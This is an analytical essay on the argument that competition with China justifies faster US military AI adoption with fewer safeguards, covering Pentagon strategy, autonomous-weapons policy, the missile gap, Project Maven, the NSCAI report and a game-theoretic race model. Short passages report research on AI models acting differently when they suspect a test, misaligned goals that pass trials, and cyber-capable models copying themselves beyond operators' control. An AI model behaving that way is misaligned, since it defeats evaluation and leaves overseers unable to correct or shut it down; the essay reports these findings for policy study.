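# The US-China AI Race and the Case for Faster Military Adoption

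## The argument in steps, and the terms it uses

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the American armed forces which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system pursues the objective its makers and users intend. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, reasoned that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so speed wins (Department of War, 2026). The unclassified text does not name China, but in American debate the rival is almost always China. Since the mid-2010s officials, commissions and companies have made the race argument, which is the claim that competition with China justifies faster military adoption of AI even if that means fewer or weaker safeguards.

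### Five premises

Advocates usually make the race argument in a sentence or two and leave most of its steps unstated. The five premises below are a reconstruction; no official has set out the argument in this form.

1. The advantage premise: the side that adopts AI sooner gains a large military advantage.
2. The rival premise: China is pursuing that advantage and is close enough to win it.
3. The cost premise: tests, rules and usage limits slow adoption enough to matter.
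4. The risk premise: falling behind would do more harm than the failures that haste brings.
5. The response premise: American acceleration will not provoke a Chinese acceleration that cancels the gain.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone may agree that AI will matter a great deal in war and that China is close behind, but still reject the conclusion if they find that safety tests delay a programme by weeks while other causes delay it by years.

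Official documents and statements contain some of the premises. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, presents the cost premise as a complaint about earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". It then states the rival premise, that competitors meanwhile kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment states the risk premise almost exactly, and the US Navy has since adopted it in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The response premise gets the least attention. Hegseth comes closest to it when he calls for pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", but he assumes this can be done.

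A smaller document, the memorandum on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how the cost and risk premises work in daily administration. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Dropping a duplicate review saves time with almost no loss of safety. The 10-day limit may reduce safety, depending on how hard the weapon is to judge. If it does, it involves a safety trade-off, meaning that someone gives up testing, oversight or restriction in exchange for speed or capability. The race argument is about these trade-offs,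 but much of what its advocates complain about is ordinary paperwork that a critic of the argument could also want to abolish.

### Four contests under one name

People who talk about an AI race with China may mean any of four contests. One is the contest to build the best models, especially frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date.

Another is to reach superintelligence first. The idea is that an AI able to train its own successors could pull ahead so fast that the state that owned it would hold a lasting strategic advantage. An essay in Palladium reasons that, on this assumption, the technology is something to pursue "at nearly any cost". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the assumption. It argues that even an AI that matched human abilities across the board would be a fast-changing ecosystem that competitors could copy,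 and that the American nuclear monopoly, the obvious precedent, lasted four years.

The race that matters most to a general is fielding, which means putting systems into the hands of military units for real use. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* expects model quality to matter less once models are good enough. Access to operational data, links to command systems and willingness to use AI in real work would then decide the race, and a three-month lead in models could vanish. The two countries also field AI differently. According to FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), China has state-directed projects, competitions and procurement channels that repeatedly bring civilian AI into its forces. The Pentagon has no comparable central control, so it is trying to achieve the same result with a handful of demonstration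 projects that the rest of the department must then copy.

Last comes the spread of AI through a whole economy, the aim of China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025.

A country that leads in one of these contests may not lead in another. According to a Russian-language account of an autumn 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, published by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models trail by some months. Yet seven of the nine most popular models in mid-September on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, were Chinese. This shows that the most capable models are not always the most popular, though it does not prove that China leads in use overall, because OpenRouter is a single platform and its figures exclude firms that buy directly from American developers. Neither ranking measures how many brigades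 or ships have a working system, which is what the rival premise is about.

### What military AI covers

Military adoption of AI covers more than weapons. The projects in Hegseth's strategy include a service that offers commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff, tools that turn intelligence into weapons, and AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of finding, tracking and striking a target. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

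An AI error matters more when nobody checks the output before it takes effect, or when the result can't be undone. In office work, someone usually reads the draft letter first, and mistakes can usually be reversed. Software is somewhat riskier. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a human to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

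Intelligence analysis is a harder case because analysts use AI when there is too much material to read, so they may miss its mistakes, and a wrong judgement can end up in plans and target lists. In target selection, a human may still reject what the system proposes, but often under time pressure, and a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. A planning tool can fail less visibly, by recommending a move that looks sound but ignores how the other side will escalate. Cyber operations pose a separate danger. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, singles out models with strong cyber skills because such a model might copy itself onto outside computers, where its operators could no longer correct it or shut it down.

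No person checks an autonomous weapon's target before it strikes. The person who activates the weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them and decides when to fire.

This range of uses complicates the risk premise, in which Hegseth treats "imperfect alignment" as a single quantity to weigh against delay. A level of error that is tolerable in a tool for travel claims may be intolerable in one that ranks targets.

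### Alignment, and test and evaluation

Hegseth's strategy does not define alignment. CNAS defines it as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives, and distinguishes misalignment from unreliability. An unreliable system has the right objective but sometimes fails to achieve it. In 1991, for example, a software timing error in a Patriot air-defence battery let through an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. A misaligned system has learned to pursue a different objective from the intended one. CNAS gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to run obstacle courses and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, but nobody could have told the difference from its results until the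 coin was moved.

Greater capability usually makes a system more reliable, but it can make misalignment worse, because a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets will get better at finding them. A wrong objective can also go unnoticed in trials if it happens to produce the right behaviour there. War is full of situations that nobody trained for, and an enemy will try to create more.

Test and evaluation is the Pentagon's name for the trials that check whether a system works and is safe, before and after fielding. The practice developed around hardware and conventional software, where engineers can trace the rules a program follows. A neural network consists of learned numbers, up to trillions of them, rather than rules that engineers can inspect. Frontier models are harder still to test because some can tell when they are being tested. On certain evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 model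 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, against under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved more. CNAS cautions, however, that up to March 2026 the worst misbehaviour had come from contrived experiments, and conduct in real deployments had been milder.

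Official policy on testing is inconsistent. The June memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, while Hegseth's January strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. In the memorandum, reliability means performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to perform outside them. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, is the closest of the four to alignment. When the GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The survey covered only ten of 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it suggests a weakness in monitoring but does not show how widespread it is.

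### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It dates from November 2012, and the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An intermediate category covers autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop.

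With any of these weapons, the commander and the operator must both be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) notes that the Pentagon also requires extensive testing and management oversight. Anyone who proposes an autonomous weapon must take it through a senior review or qualify for an exemption.

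The 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase absent from Pentagon policy, and it exempted cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials but still did not ban autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, but granted that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process.

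Two of the directive's terms are open to interpretation in ways that matter in practice. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition; American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. "Specific target group" is also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, and if they may, it is hard to say that a human selected the targets. It is equally unclear how the directive classifies AI that plans an attack but is not itself a weapon. On Just Security's reading, the United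 States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never said outright that it has none in the field.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the new version had not come out by late September. It appears not to have come out by the end of November either, so on the public record the 2023 text still stands.

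### The security dilemma and the missile gap

The response premise faces an old problem in international relations, which the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. One state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so the second state arms in reply. The first sees its fears confirmed and arms further, and both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a contest. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to draw for military AI, because a model that sorts satellite images to warn of an attack can also sort them to prepare one, and no foreign observer can see which a headquarters is doing.

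The best-known American case of racing against an overestimated rival is the "missile gap". In 1957 the US Air Force forecast, based on what Soviet factories could produce, that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast seemed believable after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By then the first Corona reconnaissance satellites were returning film, and in September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

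The United States began building up its missile forces before it had the photographs. It already had Atlas missiles on alert and Polaris submarines at sea, and in the spring of 1961 Kennedy increased the orders for Polaris and for Minuteman, a new missile kept in underground silos. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up as well, and overtook the United States in land-based missiles around 1970. It is debatable how much the American build-up caused the Soviet one, because the Soviet retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962 gave Moscow a separate reason to build.

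The *Foreign Policy* article that Minval relays describes the same logic in AI, where Washington fears that China will pull ahead unless American laboratories redouble their efforts. The comparison is strongest on method. The Air Force assumed that the rival would build whatever it could, and anyone who judges the strength of Chinese military AI by the quality of Chinese models makes the same kind of assumption. The interests are also similar. The service that stood to receive the missiles produced the alarming forecast, and today some of the companies that warn of China sell AI to the Pentagon.

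The comparison fails in other respects. The Soviet missiles of 1960 mostly did not exist, whereas the Chinese models do, and anyone can download many of them. The missile gap was also an overcount, while *Foreign Policy* argues that Washington is measuring the wrong thing. Washington looks at the performance of models and Beijing at how widely AI is used, and the United States might be behind on that second measure. A defender of the race argument can also say that planning for the high estimate was a sensible precaution in 1957, because there were no reliable photographs and underestimating the Soviet Union could have been far worse than overestimating it.

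That insurance was needed only until satellites could count launchers. Software can't be counted that way, so the nearest substitute for assessing Chinese military AI is to study procurement notices, exercises and military writings. These are better evidence of what a military wants than of what it has.

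## 2014 to 2021: how competition with China became a reason for military AI

### The Third Offset

The race argument grew out of an older American worry that rivals were catching up with the guided weapons and sensor networks the United States had used to win the 1991 Gulf War. On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a search for technologies that would keep American forces ahead for another 20 years despite Russian and Chinese challenges, as Breaking Defense (2014) reported. The effort became known as the Third Offset Strategy, where "offset" means making up for an enemy's numbers with better technology. In the 1950s the United States had built up nuclear weapons to offset a larger Soviet army, a comparison Hagel made himself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. In the 1970s it turned to stealth aircraft and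 precision-guided weapons for the same purpose.

AI was not yet central to the plan. Hagel listed robotics and autonomous systems alongside miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hagel announces push to boost US military's technological edge*. He also conceded that the Pentagon did not dominate these technologies and would need help from businesses and universities. That gave companies a say in military AI that the makers of tanks and missiles never had, because those makers had few other customers.

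In an early 2015 speech, which Small Wars Journal printed, deputy defence secretary Robert Work described a department turning back to its future needs after 13 straight years of war. By the end of that year, he had given AI a larger role by putting learning machines and human-machine teams at the core of the strategy. He reasoned that China and Russia could now build their own guided missiles, so the United States needed an advantage that would take them years to copy.

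In May 2016 Work also asked a Washington audience how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than humans, "even if they're bad". He left the question open. Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, later called this a classic security dilemma (Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). At this stage competition with China was a reason to spend money and run experiments, but nobody senior was using it to argue for less testing.

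### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was years away, because Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it made moves that strong players at first thought were mistakes.

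Three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on China Military Online, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", which Scharre cites. Elsa Kania, then also at CNAS, reported in a 2017 study that the PLA had held seminars on the match. PLA strategists took it as a sign that AI could help commanders in a contest of complex decisions. Kania also found that the PLA's early thinking about AI drew on its close study of American military programmes. This complicates the response premise, because the PLA was partly reacting to American efforts to gain an advantage.

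Articles and seminars show that AlphaGo drew interest in China, but the PLA was already working on drones and automated command systems, so the common description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" overstates the evidence. The match was also a poor guide to war, because both Go players see the whole board and obey fixed rules. A commander sees only a fraction of the battlefield, and the enemy is trying to make what he sees misleading.

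The Chinese government made its own commitment in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the plan's three goals. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level in AI technology and applications by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world generally in theory, technology and application by 2030. The plan also set output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*.

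Defence takes up a small part of the plan. One of the plan's six main tasks is military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. This task includes using AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and having military and civilian researchers share results and facilities. The plan gives no date, budget or quantity for any military system. It sets a goal of having early versions of laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI safety by 2025.

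American advocates of faster adoption most often quote the 2030 goal. It is fair evidence for the part of the rival premise that says China is pursuing a military advantage, since the Chinese government wants both world leadership in AI and the transfer of civilian AI to its armed forces. It is little evidence of how close China is to winning that advantage. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* calls the plan "aspirational", and most of the plan's goals are economic.

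### Intelligentized warfare

PLA doctrine divides modern war into stages by their dominant technology. Mechanized warfare depends on engines and armour, and informatized warfare on sensors, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare, which PLA theorists expect next, uses AI in sensing, decision-making and weapons. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of military "intelligentization", which made the theorists' term an official aim. The defence white paper of July 2019 was more cautious about timing and described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

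PLA writers hoped above all that AI would speed up command. Software would combine reports from many sensors and propose a plan, letting a commander act before the enemy understood the situation. They also expected swarms of cheap unmanned craft to exhaust defences built to stop a few expensive ones. Some saw a chance to overtake the United States because American forces had sunk so much money into aircraft carriers and other older systems.

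Another hope was that AI could help the PLA's own officers. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the PLA's newspapers complain of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with surprises. An AI adviser would be more useful to such a force than to one with recent experience of war. It would also be more dangerous, because officers who cannot judge a situation would have difficulty telling whether the AI's advice about it was sound.

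Some Chinese scholars reasoned that faster combat would lead to a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting moves too fast for human decisions. American writers called this "hyperwar". Neither country had a settled way to fight like this. According to The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons*, Beijing was pursuing a range of military AI technologies but still had not formally set out a coherent strategic framework or operational concepts for them.

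### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Before 2017 AI was far from a strategic priority for the American armed forces, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. In April of that year Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. He said it was needed to keep an advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. Maven began three months before the Chinese plan came out, so it cannot have been a response to the plan.

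The immediate problem was that American drones over Iraq and Syria filmed far more than analysts could watch. Maven's engineers had people label objects in thousands of frames of drone video, then trained image-recognition software on those frames until it could find similar objects in new footage. The software drew a box around a vehicle or a person, and an analyst interpreted the image. The software did not choose targets or fire weapons. According to Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), by April 2018 Maven was a "pathfinder" for the Third Offset and had begun to use algorithms against the Islamic State group.

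Google was one of the suppliers, and most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Google had told them that the software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. The signatories replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with strikes. They also feared the contract would hurt Google's reputation and its ability to hire. About a dozen employees resigned.

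On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles, pledging that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, for surveillance that broke international norms, for technology likely to cause overall harm, or for uses contrary to international law and human rights. He said Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

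Critics replied almost immediately that refusing military work helped China. Google had announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, so they could describe a company that turned away the Pentagon while training researchers in a country whose government wants its army to use civilian AI. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google answered that it did not work with the Chinese military and still worked with the Pentagon.

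The strongest version of the reply is that if China will build military AI anyway, an American company that abstains does not reduce the total amount of it, but only shrinks the American share or leaves the work to less scrupulous firms. This argument depends on Google having been hard to replace, and it was not. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued Maven, and by 2026 American forces were using it in the war with Iran. The protesters did not stop the Pentagon from automating drone surveillance, and there is little sign that they gave China an advantage. The Beijing centre was a separate matter, since Google could have kept or closed it regardless of what it did about Maven.

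Even so, the dispute changed the argument. Hagel and Work had cited China as a reason to build military technology. Google's critics applied the cost premise to a usage restriction, arguing that competition with China meant a supplier should not limit how its technology was used.

### Race talk, and an attempt to count it

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had warned about talk of an AI race shortly before the Google protest, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). They accept that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead, but they worry about its other effects. They group the dangers by how far a race has progressed.

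Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" makes slow deliberation about risks look weak and cooperation look naive, and it may prompt the other side to start racing. If a real race follows, competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict rises. Formal models of racing, which date from 2016 onwards, make that worry more precise. If a single company or state won, it would hold a great deal of power, gained by being fast rather than careful. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh want researchers to describe AI as a shared project for the common good rather than as a race.

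The paper warns about what could happen but does not trace any particular safety failure to race rhetoric. A defender of the race argument could also reply that if China is racing, softer language in Washington will not slow it down. That reply is stronger against the first danger than against the other two, which come from the race itself and would remain if everyone stopped using the word.

*Mainframes*, an August 2020 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how common this language was. It covered more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The researchers looked for a "competition frame", meaning any passage that described AI development as a contest between two or more actors.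 "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted. They then sorted each use by whether its purpose was to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or criticise the frame itself.

The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses of the frame were explanatory. The people who used it to motivate change came mostly from the technology industry, the US Senate and the Pentagon.

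*RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), a project to automate this kind of search, gives raw counts for articles that CSET supplied from the same three outlets and years. Human annotators found the frame in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles about AI, 43 of 537 in Defense One and 1 of 55 in *Foreign Affairs*, or about 7 per cent overall. When two annotators read the same article, they agreed 97 per cent of the time, but because the frame is so rare, two people labelling articles at random in the same proportions would agree about 87 per cent of the time.

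A later and larger CSET study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), used a computer to search more than seven million articles from 325 American news sources for set terms, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with roughly as many occurrences in 2020 as the other three combined, but it appeared in only 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 1.3 and 7 per cent, since the computer counted competitive words only within 20 characters of a mention of AI, while the annotators read whole articles.

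Neither count specifically measures talk of a race with China. Google was the organisation mentioned most often in articles with the competition frame, and more than a fifth of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. The 2015 peak came two years before the Chinese plan. That year, AI researchers signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would start a global arms race, so some of the early race talk came from people who wanted to prevent one.

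Most writing about AI in these years had nothing to do with a race. The idea of a race mattered because of who used it to demand action, and it was spreading in politics. In late 2019 Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China right now". Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal rebutted the arms-race framing in Foreign Policy (2019), quoting Yang as an example of it.

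### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Work as his deputy. Other members included the chief executive of Oracle, the incoming chief executive of Amazon, Microsoft's chief scientist and the head of AI at Google's cloud business, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. The last two abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. These commissioners understood the technology far better than most officials did, and several ran companies that would sell it to the government.

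The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. It called China "an AI peer" and wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with it, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The commission judged China a peer in many areas and ahead in some applications, and it took seriously China's ambition to lead the world within a decade. It used "peer" to describe AI in general, and did not show that the PLA had fielded at least as much military AI as the United States.

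NSCAI concluded in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that the United States "must act now to field AI systems", and it set the Pentagon a 2025 deadline for making the armed forces "AI-ready". According to its chapter *AI and Warfare*, this means that troops have basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI widely. A force could therefore meet the target without fielding any autonomous weapons.

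The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, and government spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Pentagon figure as a five-fold rise. It also credits the commission's report with a lasting influence on policy and appointments, and links it to the controls on chip exports to China that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022.

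The commission's position on safety differed from the one Hegseth took five years later. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of its report, warns that as battles come to depend on AI, states could come under pressure "to rapidly field new and untested systems" and could favour weapons that react too quickly for a human to intervene. The commission recommended more testing at home, shared standards with allies, and talks in which Washington would explain to Moscow and Beijing how an unsafe system might start a war by accident.

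However, the commission saw most of the danger abroad. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and lawful autonomous weapons, and that there was little evidence of equally rigorous procedures in Russia or China. For Russia, it cited ground robots that had performed badly in Syria. Its evidence on China was weaker. China had published nothing like Directive 3000.09, and a Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised an armed drone as able to carry out autonomous strikes. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the drone can do. A state that publishes no rules may have none or may keep them secret, as the commission acknowledged.

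The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three main reasons. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify a ban, because states would have to let inspectors read their weapons' code, and none would allow it. Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would bind only the countries that kept their word. The commission also objected to requiring human approval for every step of an attack, arguing that commanders might then use unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

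The commission's point about verification is the hardest to answer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret programme. Yet the commission did not apply the point consistently. It urged the United States, Russia and China each to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It granted that nobody could verify these declarations either, but thought they "could still be stabilizing" (NSCAI). It seems to have treated the two cases differently because the nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would have taken away something the United States wanted.

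### Scharre's answer to the arms race

Scharre published his essay three months after the commission reported. His case against the phrase "arms race" begins with the point that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, though he still considers it important. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900, after industrialisation, Europe produced 62 per cent and China 6, and military power had shifted in the same direction. Scharre expects the largest gains from AI to come in the same way, through the whole economy, so he accepts a version of the advantage premise in which weapons play a minor part.

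He then applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition between two comparable rivals drives them to increase military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5 per cent. The United States and China may be such rivals, but the spending does not meet the definition. Bloomberg Government had estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

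Even $8 billion would have been little more than 1 per cent of a $700 billion budget, so the United States could have given the commission everything it asked for and still not have been in an arms race by Wallace's standard. But AI spending itself would have risen five-fold in four years, or about 50 per cent a year. Software is also cheap beside ships and missiles, so two armies could compete hard over it without raising their total budgets enough to meet that standard. A supporter of the race argument can therefore accept everything Scharre says about the definition and still make essentially the same argument.

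Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous, whatever it is called. One danger is that if each side automates to keep up with the other, both may end up with forces that act faster than their leaders can decide, and neither will have gained an advantage. He compares this with financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. War has no equivalent of the market regulators who can halt trading for everyone at once.

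The other danger is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field systems before they finish testing them. His best example, from outside AI, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift as the aircraft descends, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that condition caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 service members.

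This example also shows that an organisation as slow as the Pentagon can still rush, contrary to an argument that advocates of speed rely on. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A programme can lose years to paperwork and funding, then try to recover a few months by skipping tests. If that is the usual pattern, the cost premise fails in an important way, because the tests that get cut are not what made the programme slow.

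Scharre and the commission both wanted the United States to adopt military AI and to test it much better, so they disagree less than the title of his essay suggests. He cites the commission's chapter on autonomous weapons as an example of how to compete while admitting the risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* also highlighted the chapter's warning about unintended escalation.

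The commission and Scharre disagreed about how ready the Pentagon was to produce safe AI weapons. The commission trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures, although it wrote in the same report that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing. Scharre cited a 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". He also wanted American officials to stop claiming that there was an AI arms race, because the claim gives other states a reason to take shortcuts. This advice was hard for the commission to follow because it was asking Congress for billions of dollars on the grounds that China might win.

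## 2016 to 2026: what models of a race predict about safety

Game theorists have modeled races to build a dangerous technology to work out when competitors have an incentive to cut corners on safety. Their simplified models show what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions, not what the Pentagon or the PLA actually does.

### Racing to the Precipice

Later work most often starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is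 also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which harms everyone.

How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds another team winning, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus enmity if another team succeeds. A team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Because enmity is measured relative to disaster, it can fall if a team comes to fear disaster more, even if relations between the teams do not improve.

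Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, but with only that chance of avoiding disaster, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard, where *e* is enmity. The laggard stays behind as long as

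*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's best safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the rule in the paper. Taking more care than that would give the laggard a reason to gamble, and taking less would add risk for no benefit.

A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. At that level the laggard gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the laggard would get 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from staying behind.

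In the model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The percentages themselves are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales.

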